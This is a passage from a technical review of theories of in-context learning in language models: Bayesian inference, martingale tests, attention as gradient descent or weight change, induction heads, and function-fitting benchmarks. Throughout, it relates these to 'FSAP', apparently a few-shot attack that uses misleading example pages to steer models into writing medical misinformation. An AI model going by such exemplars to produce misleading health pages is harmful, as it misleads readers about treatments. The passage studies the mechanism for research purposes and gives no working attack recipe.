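5B² × [((1 − α)/α) × e^(−Dk/2) + (T − 1) × e^(−Ck)]

Here α is the prior probability of the true type, T is the number of types, B bounds the size of the functions' values, and C and D depend on how well each exemplar separates the true type from the others. If α is 0.01, then (1 − α)/α is 99, the same as the starting odds against the list in the table. Each exemplar multiplies the exponential terms by a constant below one, so the bound shrinks exponentially. The number of exemplars needed to keep it small grows only with the logarithm of T. Uncertainty about the function usually shrinks more slowly. For example, a model that has inferred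 that a relation is linear still has to estimate the slope from noisy points.

In an experiment with two types of task, linear and non-linear, a GPT-2-style transformer needed about three examples to come close to a Bayesian predictor that already knew the type. FSAP's main runs also used three exemplars, but that is a coincidence. In a harder version of the experiment with three types, the model identified the type more slowly when there was more noise. Wakayama and Suzuki argue that benchmarks with few examples mainly measure whether a model can identify the type of task, and that longer prompts also measure how well it learns within that type. On this view, an attack with three exemplars depends mostly on whether the model can identify the type of task.

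They also examine inputs whose distribution at test time differs from that in training, while the tasks stay the same. The posterior variance depends only on the new prompts. The Bayes gap can change by at most an amount proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of the old and new prompts, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The gap may therefore grow as the inputs shift further from the training data, but a particular shift may do little harm.

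The theory is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. It assumes squared loss, numeric exemplars whose order carries no information, and a test task drawn from the same mixture as the training tasks. The exponential bound also assumes that each new exemplar, on average, provides evidence against every wrong type. Wakayama and Suzuki's theorem on how pre-training shrinks the Bayes gap further assumes uniform attention, meaning that the transformer gives every exemplar equal weight and averages them, much as a conditional neural process does. Ordinary transformers learn to give different tokens different weights, though the GPT-2-style model showed similar trends in the experiments.

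The split between Bayes gap and variance holds for any predictor, even a terrible one, which would have a large gap. The split alone therefore can't show that language models are Bayesian. That would also require a small gap, which these theorems don't establish for a language model continuing a prompt of web pages.

### A test on real models

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested existing language models for the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. They concluded that the models' in-context learning is not Bayesian.

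Suppose a Bayesian starts with a uniform prior over a coin's probability of heads and sees five heads in eight flips. The probability of heads on the ninth flip is then 6/10. The probability of heads on the tenth will be 7/11 if the ninth is heads and 6/11 if it is tails. Before the ninth flip, the prediction for the tenth is the average of these two, weighted by how likely each case is, which is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6. Imagining the ninth flip provides no information about the coin, so it shouldn't change the prediction on average. The martingale property requires the same for every later flip.

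Suppose a language model also gives heads a probability of 0.6 on the ninth flip. If it generates heads, it gives heads a probability of 0.70 on the next flip, and if it generates tails, 0.55. The average is 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.64. On average, the model's probability of heads has risen from 0.6 to 0.64, even though the only new information it received was its own output. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

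They illustrate why this matters with a trial of a headache drug. The company has results for 50 of its 100 patients so far and uses a language model to predict the rest. If the martingale property fails, the forecast can depend on which patient the model predicts first, even though the order of patients is irrelevant.

Falck and colleagues ran the test on versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, using simulated coin flips, numbers from a bell curve, and short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses. With 50 observed coin flips and 25 generated ones, most models behaved much like the Bayesian reference, although GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Violations were more common with 100 generated flips. On the bell-curve numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on the medical texts. They also measured how fast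 the models' uncertainty fell as the models saw more coin flips. It fell more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and closer to that rate for Mistral and the largest GPT-3 model.

The failures on long sequences are weak evidence against approximate Bayesian inference because, as Falck and colleagues point out, small errors build up. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step has a 22% chance of making at least one over 25 steps, but a 63% chance over 100. The bell-curve and medical failures are stronger evidence because they appeared in short continuations, half as long as the observed data.

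The test also assumes that the order of the data carries no information. That is true of simulated coin flips, but language models learn from text written by people, where order usually matters and even lists of "random" numbers have patterns. A perfect Bayesian predictor of such text might predict drift in the next few items, and would then fail the martingale test. So the results refute the claim that the models treat exemplars as an unordered sample and update on them by Bayes' rule, but not the broader idea that models infer latent concepts from documents.

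### How large the violations are

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian and ask how much worse their predictions are as a result. They measure the difference in bits. Recording a fair coin flip takes one bit, and a worse predictor needs more bits on average. After 256 observations, two Qwen2.5 models needed 0.011 and 0.020 bits more than the Bayesian predictor for binary sequences, and 0.022 and 0.039 bits more for sequences with four symbols. (Before scoring, Chlon and colleagues mixed in a small uniform probability so that no symbol had a probability near zero.)

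They also prove that the average loss from using a single ordering of the examples equals the loss of a prediction averaged over many orderings, plus a term that is never negative. This term measures how much order sensitivity adds to the loss, and averaging predictions over several orderings avoids that increase.

Chlon and colleagues found that the models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian predictions than to the observed frequencies, especially with few observations. For long sequences the two are nearly the same, so a model could come close to the Bayesian prediction just by copying the observed frequencies. They differ most when data is scarce. After a single head, the observed frequency of tails is zero, but a Bayesian still gives tails some probability.

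This is a good reply to the claim that any violation of the martingale property is fatal. But the very small differences come from prompts with 256 observations, far more than few-shot prompts contain. The approximation was looser with less data. When the smaller Qwen model had to continue a list of paired numbers, its prediction of the next digit was 0.39 bits from the Bayesian one after 25 pairs and 0.13 bits after 100.

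In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that random numbers are an artificial test, and use ordinary multiple-choice questions instead. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the context. Its probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Starting the context with five answers the model had generated separately removed most of the drift. They conclude that the violation of the martingale property is largely temporary for questions of this kind. They also note that a stable average is necessary for the property but doesn't prove it.

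Even a full pass would not show that a model had inferred anything about the question. A program that repeats one of its earlier answers, picked at random, would also pass. It satisfies the martingale property exactly, because the mix of answers stays the same on average.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) summarises evidence that transformers trained for the purpose can approximate Bayesian inference from their context, but that general-purpose language models respond to the order of exchangeable data and weight evidence by its position in the prompt. FSAP relies on general-purpose models, so the order of three misleading pages in the prompt might change what they write, even if the Bayesian account is roughly right about them.

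### Memorising tasks or generalising from them

Xie and colleagues' transformer failed on new concepts, while Kirsch and colleagues' transformer, trained on thousands of tasks, could learn new ones. The Bayesian account also has to explain this difference. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that both behaviours can be Bayesian, with different priors.

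They trained transformers on three kinds of artificial task. The simplest involves drawing balls from urns. They created urns with different mixtures of colours, and each training sequence was a series of balls drawn from one urn. A memorising predictor has a prior only over the urns in the training data, so it works out which of them the balls probably came from. A generalising predictor has a prior over all possible urns, so in practice it counts the balls of each colour and adds a small correction.

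For example, suppose training included just two urns, one with 80% red balls and the other with 20%. A new sequence has six red balls out of ten. The memorising predictor assigns odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the 80% urn, and a probability of 0.76 that the next ball is red. The generalising predictor assigns a probability of 7/12, or 0.58. If the balls come from one of the two training urns, the memorising predictor does better. If they come from a new urn with 60% red balls, the memorising predictor's estimate will move towards 0.8 as the sequence gets longer, while the generalising predictor's will move towards the correct value of 0.6.

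Wurgaft and colleagues found that the transformers mostly behaved like one of these two predictors. They memorised when trained on few tasks and generalised when trained on many. With intermediate numbers of tasks, they generalised early in training and later switched to memorising, an effect called transient generalisation. The early generalisation is a little surprising, because the memorising predictor nearly always has the lower loss on the training data.

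The explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor has to store every training task, so it becomes more complex as the number of tasks grows, and neural networks tend to learn simple solutions first. Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a second level of Bayesian inference, this time over the two predictors:

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−a) × ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is than the generalising predictor's, and ΔC is the penalty for its extra complexity. γ and a are constants. Early in training, the penalty outweighs the loss term and the network generalises. The loss term grows with N and eventually outweighs the penalty, so the network memorises. With many training tasks, the penalty is large and the two predictors give similar outputs, so the switch to memorising comes very late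 or perhaps never.

With three fitted constants (the third is part of the complexity penalty), this model predicted the transformers' outputs very well across many training runs, without using their weights. In linear regression it explained 97% of the variance. Wider networks memorised more, which fits the idea that the complexity penalty is weaker for them. Wurgaft and colleagues note that two other groups reached a similar trade-off from different theories.

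This helps to explain the earlier results. Xie and colleagues' data had only five concepts, which a transformer could easily have memorised. Memorising Kirsch and colleagues' thousands of tasks would have been much harder. The results differ in the expected direction, although the experiments also differ in many other ways.

It also shows that part of the dispute over whether in-context learning is Bayesian is about what "Bayesian" means. Raventós and colleagues, who had found the same shift as the number of tasks grew, called the generalising behaviour non-Bayesian because it isn't the best response to the tasks actually in the training data. Wurgaft and colleagues call it Bayesian because it is the best response to the wider distribution those tasks came from. They agree about the behaviour but judge it against different priors. The martingale results are a separate problem, since changing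 the prior wouldn't make a model Bayesian if its predictions depend on the order of exchangeable data.

Aswadi and colleagues reproduced both the effect of more tasks and transient generalisation by having the trained transformers continue sequences and estimating the posterior from the results, as they had for the zeros and ones. Comparing predictions instead can mislead, because two different posteriors with the same mean give the same prediction. In linear regression, prompts from outside the training distribution produced a posterior that matched neither the memorising nor the generalising predictor. Aswadi and colleagues can't tell whether the transformer really differs from both or their method fails on such prompts. They also don't know whether the method would work on large language models.

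Wurgaft and colleagues could predict whether a network would memorise its training tasks or learn a general solution because they knew how many tasks it had trained on and how those tasks were related. Nobody knows either of these things for a model trained on web text, or even what should count as one task. Such a model could have memorised "misleading page about a COVID-19 treatment" as a familiar type of document, or it could have learned something more general about how misleading pages relate to the facts. Either way, it would produce much the same page on topics that are common in the training data.

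## How can a prompt act like training when the weights stay fixed?

The Bayesian account doesn't explain how a network with fixed weights computes its predictions. Some researchers think the activations carry out something like gradient descent. Others have shown that a prompt has the same effect on the output as a temporary change to the weights. Still others have found parts of the network that match the new input to earlier text and copy what came after it. All three explanations involve attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer.

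### Attention as a weighted lookup

A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to each vector, and then a feed-forward network processes each vector separately.

Attention multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the current token's query q with an earlier token's key kᵢ is a score for how well they match. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

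output = Σ vᵢ exp(q·kᵢ) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ)

Attention is like a dictionary lookup that returns a blend of all the entries, with better matches counting for more, instead of the one entry whose key matches exactly. Transformers divide the match scores by the square root of the number of components in a key. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) explains that this keeps the scores from growing too large. Each layer usually has several attention heads, which do all this in parallel with different matrices.

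Suppose the exemplars are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, and an attention head uses the exemplars' inputs as keys, their outputs as values and the new input as the query. The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, which softmax turns into attention weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. The output is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 4 = 3.9. If the rule is "double the input", the right answer is 6, but the head has mostly copied the output of the exemplar that matched best.

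### One step of gradient descent

Without the softmax, the same head can get the right answer. Linear attention multiplies each value by its raw score and adds the results, giving 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying by a constant of 0.2 gives 6.

This is also the prediction that one step of gradient descent would give. Take the model ŷ = wx, with a single weight w, and measure its error on the exemplars by the squared loss:

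L(w) = ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient of this loss is Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. If w starts at zero, the gradient is −Σ yᵢxᵢ. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a step size η, so the new weight is

w₁ = η Σ yᵢxᵢ

and the prediction at a new input x is

w₁x = η Σ yᵢ(xᵢx)

The right-hand side is linear attention with inputs as keys, outputs as values and x as the query. In the example, w₁ = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2, and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. Attention gives the same number without computing w₁, because it multiplies each xᵢ by x before summing rather than after. The derivation is the same when the inputs are vectors, except that the product of xᵢ and x becomes a dot product.

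The prediction depends heavily on the step size. A step of 0.2 is exactly right for these two exemplars because it equals 1/(1² + 2²). If we add a third exemplar, (3, 6), which follows the same rule, w₁ becomes 5.6 and the prediction rises to 16.8, though the correct answer is still 6. Averaging the loss over the exemplars only reduces the error. The step then has to be 0.4 to give 6 with two exemplars, and adding the third still moves the prediction to 11.2. A layer with a fixed step size can therefore only suit the typical prompt.

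Two groups developed this connection in late 2022. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer with suitable weights can take a gradient step on an exemplar. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, built on work by Schlag and colleagues to find a simpler construction that needs only one layer of linear attention. When they trained such a layer on random linear regression problems, the learned weights matched the ones they had built by hand, apart from a difference in scaling. On inputs larger than those used in training, the layer's error grew just as gradient descent's did.

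Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, then proved that if the inputs and the true coefficients come from a standard normal distribution, the single linear-attention layer with the lowest training loss takes exactly one gradient step. Under some symmetry assumptions, the best layer still takes one step on a linear regression problem when the training data come from nonlinear functions, because its architecture allows nothing better. A network can therefore run gradient descent on its exemplars and still fail to recover the function that produced them.

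Deeper networks do more than plain gradient descent. Akyürek and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of different depths on noiseless linear regression. The predictions of one-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, which fits a line while penalizing large weights, and those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, which has no such penalty. In a deep network, Akyürek's team could decode the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ from the activations at about layer 7 and the least-squares weights at about layer 12, so the network seems to compute some of the same quantities as a textbook algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues also found that networks with several layers of linear attention beat the same number of plain gradient steps, and were better described by a variant of gradient descent that also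 transforms the inputs at each step.

All of these experiments used networks trained only on regression. The exact match also requires linear attention and a prompt in which each input shares a token with its output. Von Oswald and colleagues relaxed both conditions with some success. When inputs and outputs were separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to copy each pair into one token in its first layer and take a gradient step in its second. With softmax attention, the match was looser. Adding a feed-forward network before the attention layer let the model fit sine waves by turning the inputs into features linearly related to the output. They say their findings cover only small transformers and simple regression problems.

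A more recent version of the idea covers prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and a score for each. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) proves that attention can weight the attempts by their scores, much as a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm does. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions, and the result doesn't apply to FSAP, whose prompts contain no scores.

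### An equivalent change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derived a result that applies to ordinary transformers and to any prompt. After attention, the feed-forward network begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W. Let a be the output of attention for the current token alone, and c its output when the rest of the prompt is present. With the prompt, the network computes Wc. To get the same result without the prompt, we need a change ΔW for which

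(W + ΔW)a = Wc

which means that ΔW must turn a into W(c − a). This matrix does so, provided a isn't zero:

ΔW = W(c − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

We can check this by multiplying the matrix by a. The product aᵀa equals ‖a‖², which cancels the denominator and leaves W(c − a). The matrix has rank one, meaning all its rows are multiples of aᵀ. Other matrices would also work, but this one has the smallest sum of squared entries.

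Here is a case with two dimensions:

```
W = [1 0]     a = [1]     c = [3]
    [1 2]         [1]         [1]
```

With the prompt, the network computes Wc = (3, 5). Without it, the result would be Wa = (1, 3). The prompt has changed attention's output by c − a = (2, 0), and W turns this into (2, 2). Since ‖a‖² = 2, the formula gives

```
ΔW = ½ [2] [1 1] = [1 1]     W + ΔW = [2 1]
       [2]         [1 1]              [2 3]
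```

and the new matrix times a is (3, 5), as required. Most transformers also have connections that carry attention's output around the feed-forward network, so the full result includes a change to a bias term and applies layer by layer. Dherin and colleagues checked it on a ten-layer transformer, and the two computations agreed to about six decimal places.

The derivation doesn't show that the prompt has trained the model, because it doesn't assume that the prompt contains examples, that the examples are correct, or that the model has had any training. As Dherin and colleagues point out, a prompt of random words also has an equivalent weight change, and so does a prompt to a network with random weights. They also show that, as the prompt grows one token at a time, the successive weight changes take the form of gradient descent, but they note that this follows from algebra. Any sequence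 of weight changes has this form if one can pick a new loss function for each step.

The identity also holds if a recurrent network replaces attention. When Dherin and colleagues tried this, the implied weight changes did not settle as the prompt got longer, whereas with attention they shrank towards zero. The identity therefore holds whether or not a model learns well from its prompt.

The weight change also depends on the current token. Suppose another token has an attention output of (1, −1) without the prompt. Multiplying this by the ΔW above gives zero, so the weight change has no effect there, although the prompt might well have changed the model's output for that token. Ordinary fine-tuning produces the same weights for every input, but a model writing a web page would need a different ΔW for each new token. Computing each ΔW requires c, which comes from running the model on the prompt,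 so we can't use the formula to predict in advance what a prompt will do.

The evidence that these changes amount to learning comes from experiments on linear regression. The implied weight changes reduced the test error much as fine-tuning on the same examples did, and pointed in similar directions. In a one-layer model, Dherin and colleagues also replaced the prompt with a single fixed weight change, fitted to a sample of up to 100 queries. As the sample grew, this came close to matching the full prompt on new queries. These results are encouraging, but they may not carry over to a prompt of three web pages, which lacks the clear error to reduce that a regression problem has.

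### Matching and copying

A network can also continue a pattern without fitting anything. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes attention heads that complete repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely.

If A is followed by B in a prompt, predicting B when A appears again takes two layers. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that a head in an earlier layer first copies information about A into B's vector. When A appears again, a head in a later layer uses it to find the vector containing that information, and copies B. The first step is necessary because B's vector would otherwise have nothing connecting it to A.

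Few-shot translation takes more than exact copying. In a prompt of English words and their French translations, an induction head could complete a second "cheese →" with "fromage". But if "goodbye" hasn't appeared before, the head can only match the arrow, and copying what followed an earlier arrow gives a French word with the wrong meaning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* argues that these heads also play a major role in more general in-context learning, in both small and large models. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested this on widely used language models by disabling the top 1% or 3% of heads, ranked by how well they matched repeated tokens. It concludes that few-shot learning depends on these heads and that they can match patterns approximately.

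In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head, which copies whole words by meaning. These heads handle tasks such as translating a word, while the token-by-token heads handle text that a model can only copy exactly, such as nonsense strings. When the researchers disabled the token-by-token heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. A paraphrase of an exemplar could look like a newly written document, even if the model had inferred nothing about the relation between queries and documents.

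Kernel regression is a smoother form of matching. It predicts a weighted average of the exemplars' outputs, in which similar exemplars count for more:

ŷ = Σ yᵢK(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ)

The kernel K measures the similarity between two inputs. If K(x, xᵢ) is exp(x·xᵢ), this is the softmax attention that gave 3.9 in the earlier example. As long as the weights are positive, the prediction must lie between the smallest and largest exemplar outputs. No positive weights could produce a prediction of 6 from outputs of 2 and 4, whereas the gradient step fitted a slope and extrapolated from it.

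Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, prove that under assumptions similar to Xie and colleagues', the Bayesian prediction approaches a kernel regression as the number of exemplars grows, though some error remains. They tested this on GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, using film reviews labelled positive or negative. For each attention head, they averaged the exemplars' labels, weighted by the head's attention to each exemplar. With the best head, this average matched 89.2% of the model's predictions.

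That is striking for a single head, but this head was the best of 448. Any method that classifies reviews well will also agree with an accurate model most of the time. When Han and colleagues used one head for six classification tasks, it reproduced between 62% and 82% of the model's predictions. They also acknowledge that kernel regression can't explain why the order of the exemplars matters, or why models often cope well with random labels.

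### Do language models really use gradient descent?

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, made the boldest claim about real language models, that in-context learning is a form of implicit fine-tuning. They rewrote attention in the form of gradient descent and found that prompting and actual fine-tuning behaved similarly in several respects on real tasks.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that showing that some weights would make a transformer perform gradient descent falls far short of showing that pre-training finds such weights. Experiments on networks trained only on regression problems don't show this either, because those networks are tested on the task they were trained on. Pre-training might still favour similar solutions if, as Brown and colleagues suggested, ordinary documents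 also contain runs of similar items. This is plausible, but it needs evidence from language models.

Shen and colleagues therefore looked at the weights of LLaMA-7B. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero for a model of this size. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. I don't find this decisive, because von Oswald and colleagues noted that many different weights give the same result. Only certain products of the matrices matter, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product. A better objection is that the constructed step size depends on the number of exemplars, and the construction doesn't explain how a model would adjust it.

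The order of the exemplars provides another test, because it affects a language model's predictions but not the result of standard gradient descent, which adds up the gradients from all the examples. A defender could appeal to online gradient descent, which processes examples one at a time and may never reach the best solution. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, reports that the construction becomes online gradient descent when each token can attend only to earlier ones, as in most language models. However, Shen and colleagues had already compared prompting LLaMA with two order-sensitive ways of fine-tuning it, and prompting was much more sensitive to order across ten orderings of eight news-classification exemplars.

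Shen and colleagues compared the outputs of LLaMA when prompted with up to eight exemplars and when fine-tuned on the same ones. The two methods favoured different tokens. Reordering the exemplars in a prompt changed the model's top ten tokens less than switching from prompting to fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning on eight news examples gave 42% accuracy, and fine-tuning on 512 gave 69%. They suggest that prompting works better with so few examples because the model recognises the task and uses what it has already learned.

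These results are good evidence against the claim that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the network performs gradient descent on a small model encoded in its activations. That process might use its own loss function and take only a step or two, whereas Shen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes through the data. They also tried updating only the parts of the network that earlier work had pointed to, but they couldn't test every possible part. This second claim will be hard to refute until someone specifies which part of a language model does the learning. Shen and colleagues call the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent an open hypothesis.

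### What this means for reproducing a pattern

The mechanism matters because different mechanisms can continue the same prompt in opposite ways. Suppose a model's early layers represent each treatment as +1 if it works and −1 if it doesn't, and each page as +1 if it recommends the treatment and −1 if it warns against it. Three pages that recommend useless treatments are then three copies of the exemplar (−1, +1). The new query is about a treatment that works, so its input x is +1.

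Kernel regression averages the outputs, which are all +1, so it predicts an accurate page that recommends the treatment. One gradient step on ŷ = wx, with a step size of ⅓, gives w = −1 and predicts a misleading page that warns against the treatment. With a constant term added to the model, the same step would predict zero, halfway between the two. Gradient descent can therefore recover "contradict the evidence" from these exemplars only if the model has the right features and form.

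The weight-change identity is compatible with all of these outcomes, since each has its own ΔW.

Copying requires the least from the model. Induction heads could copy an exemplar's layout, phrases and arguments without representing the medical evidence. This would help most in FSAP's same-query variant, where the exemplars already contain arguments about the treatment in question. In the cross-query variant, the model could still copy the style of a misleading page, but it would have to get the claims about the new treatment from somewhere else. A transformer can in principle do any of this with fixed weights, but it takes experiments to establish how reliably GPT-4o or any other model does it.

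## How accurately do language models fit functions from examples?

The most direct test of function recovery is to put some of a function's points in a prompt and compare the model's answer at a new point with the true value. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) ran this test on random functions, which a model can't have memorised. They drew the functions from a known distribution, so they could also estimate how well an ideal learner would do with the same examples.

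### Random functions and two reference curves

The distribution is a Gaussian process, which assigns probabilities to whole curves. Its kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated, given the distance between the inputs. For one kernel in the study, the correlation at distance d is e^(−d/ℓ). The constant ℓ is the length scale, and a larger ℓ means outputs stay similar over longer distances.

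Suppose the outputs average zero and the only example is a noiseless output of 10 at x = 5. If the length scale ℓ is 8, the correlation between this output and the one at x = 7 is 0.78, so the best guess at x = 7 is 7.8. If ℓ is 1, the correlation is only 0.14 and the best guess is 1.4, because the example is too far away to help much. Gaussian-process regression does the same with many examples, allowing for noise and for overlap in the information they provide. If it uses the kernel that generated the function, it gives the Bayesian prediction, and no other method has a lower error on average.

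Akata and colleagues generated functions with a rough kernel (Matérn ½), which produces jagged curves, and a smooth one (squared exponential), which produces gentle waves. They used length scales of 1 and 8 for each kernel. The functions took one to four numbers as input, each from 0 to 29, and the researchers added noise to the outputs. Each prompt contained 0 to 49 examples and an instruction to reply with only an estimate. The main experiments used open-weight Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

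They compared the models' average errors with two reference curves. One is the error of Gaussian-process regression on the same examples, which should be close to the lowest achievable. The other is the expected error of a program that copies the output of the nearest example. In the case above, this program would answer 10 for either length scale. A network could do something similar using induction heads, which match and copy, so an error well below the copying curve suggests that the model is doing more than matching and copying.

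### Better than copying

The Qwen models' errors were well below the copying curve and generally approached the Gaussian-process curve as the number of examples grew. The 14-billion-parameter model did noticeably better than the 8-billion one, but the 32-billion model did not improve significantly on the 14-billion one.

The comparison with copying may be less demanding than it looks. The paper gives the functions and the noise the same variance, 0.001. A copied output brings its own noise with it, so even if the nearest example is at exactly the right input, the squared error averages 0.002. A program that always answered zero would also have an average squared error of 0.002, half from the function and half from the noise. With these settings, copying can't beat a constant guess, and a model can beat copying just by staying near the average. (The paper also implies that the outputs span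 a range of about 1, which would fit a larger variance and make copying harder to beat.)

Closeness to the Gaussian-process curve is better evidence, especially with a length scale of 8, where the examples carry a lot of information about the new output. With a length scale of 1, they often carry little. After three examples, at most about a fifth of the range from 0 to 29 is within one unit of an example, so even an ideal learner mostly has to guess near the average. Small differences between predictors may then be due to chance. This might explain why, after a few examples, the Qwen models sometimes had lower error than Gaussian-process regression, which shouldn't happen on average if the regression is optimal.

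It might also explain why Akata and colleagues found no noticeable difference in error between functions of one input and functions of four. With four inputs, the nearest of 49 random examples is typically seven or more units away, so at a length scale of 1 its output is almost unrelated to the right answer.

The results for Qwen-3 don't hold for every model. Of three Llama models, only the largest, with 70 billion parameters, ever beat the copying curve, and only occasionally. The smallest had errors far larger than the outputs. Google's Gemma models did better, but two Mistral models did very poorly, and the larger one did worse.

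### What kind of function the models expect

With few examples, a learner's predictions have to rely on its bias toward certain kinds of functions. To infer Qwen-3's bias, Akata and colleagues calculated how probable its predictions were under Gaussian-process regression with various kernels. For functions of one input, the predictions were most probable under the rough kernel and least probable under the smooth one. That would be a surprising bias, since people tend to expect smooth functions.

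However, the researchers point out that this method is biased toward rough kernels. A rough kernel allows a wider range of values at a new input than a smooth one, so a prediction some way from the centre of the range can be fairly probable under the rough kernel but very improbable under the smooth one. When the researchers analysed predictions from a Gaussian process that used the smooth kernel, these too appeared to favour the rough one. After the researchers corrected for this bias, the language models' predictions were more probable under smoother kernels in some cases. The preference for short length scales remained, so the evidence that the models favour functions that change over short distances is stronger than the evidence that they favour jagged ones.

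Akata and colleagues changed these expectations by training small add-on matrices on smooth functions, using either supervised fine-tuning on the right answers or reinforcement learning that rewarded small errors. Both methods moved the 8-billion-parameter model's error towards the Gaussian-process curve on new functions. But supervised fine-tuning seemed to fit the model too closely to smooth functions, and reinforcement learning carried over better to rough ones. How well a model fits the same examples can therefore depend on its earlier training.

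### Regression and hidden states

*From Words to Numbers* (Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 language models on regression with 50 examples per prompt. In one task, the output was a linear function of one of three inputs, and the other two were irrelevant. Claude 3 Opus had a mean absolute error of 0.14, close to the 0.12 of linear regression, which correctly assumes a linear function from the start. GPT-4's error was 2.26, and that of a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, was 5.32. A random forest predicts averages of outputs it has seen and so fits straight lines poorly, which makes Claude 3 Opus's near match with linear regression more impressive than its lead over the random forest. On the linear tasks, every language model also beat a program that always predicts the average of the examples.

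They then wrote some new non-linear functions, to reduce the chance that the models had met them in training. One was a rising line with waves:

y = x + 10 sin(5πx/100) + 10 cos(6πx/100)

Eight of the ten best methods on this function were language models. The models struggled when a neural network with random weights generated the outputs, but they still generally did better than simple guesses. The first function may have been easier because a wavy line is a familiar shape, even if its formula is new.

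Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, tested sequences instead of input-output pairs. Xie and colleagues had trained their networks on data from hidden Markov models, but this study gave such data to ordinary Qwen and Llama models only in the prompt. Dai, Gao and colleagues built 234 hidden Markov models and had the language models predict the next observation after seeing between 4 and 2,048 earlier ones. They compared the results with those of the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden states, and gave it the true probabilities.

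The language models came close to the reference when the sequences were fairly predictable and the influence of past hidden states faded quickly. They also did better than Baum–Welch, the usual algorithm for estimating a hidden Markov model from data. When the influence of past states faded slowly, the models needed much longer sequences, and in some of the hardest settings they still fell short of the reference. The models may have done well without inferring the hidden states, because when past states matter little, a program that knows the true probabilities can use only the latest observation and still do nearly as well as the reference.

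### The first few examples

FSAP's main runs used three examples, far fewer than most of these experiments did. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Are Good In-Context Function Learners* (Voudouris, Akata and Schulz, 2025), gave small Llama models up to 199 examples but plotted the errors only from the tenth trial onwards because the initial errors were "very large".

In *Variable names provide priors*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models with fewer examples. They gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, rows from 20 scientific datasets and had them predict one column from the others. Some prompts named the variables and others gave only the numbers. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. The last column of the table gives the median for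 the three best conventional machine-learning methods.

| Examples | Models, with names | Models, without names | Conventional methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | −13.4 | – |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

With five examples and no column names, the language models did about as well as always predicting the average, and they did worse than the average with names but no examples. They needed both, because the names helped them guess the kind of relation and the examples helped them estimate the numbers. With 100 examples, the names hardly mattered. Names from an unrelated field didn't help at all, and shuffling the right names among the columns removed most of the benefit.

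Nafar, Venable and Kordjamshidi (2024), in *Learning vs Retrieval*, found a similar advantage for named variables in older models such as GPT-4. The models were still learning from the numbers, since replacing the outputs with random ones made their predictions much worse.

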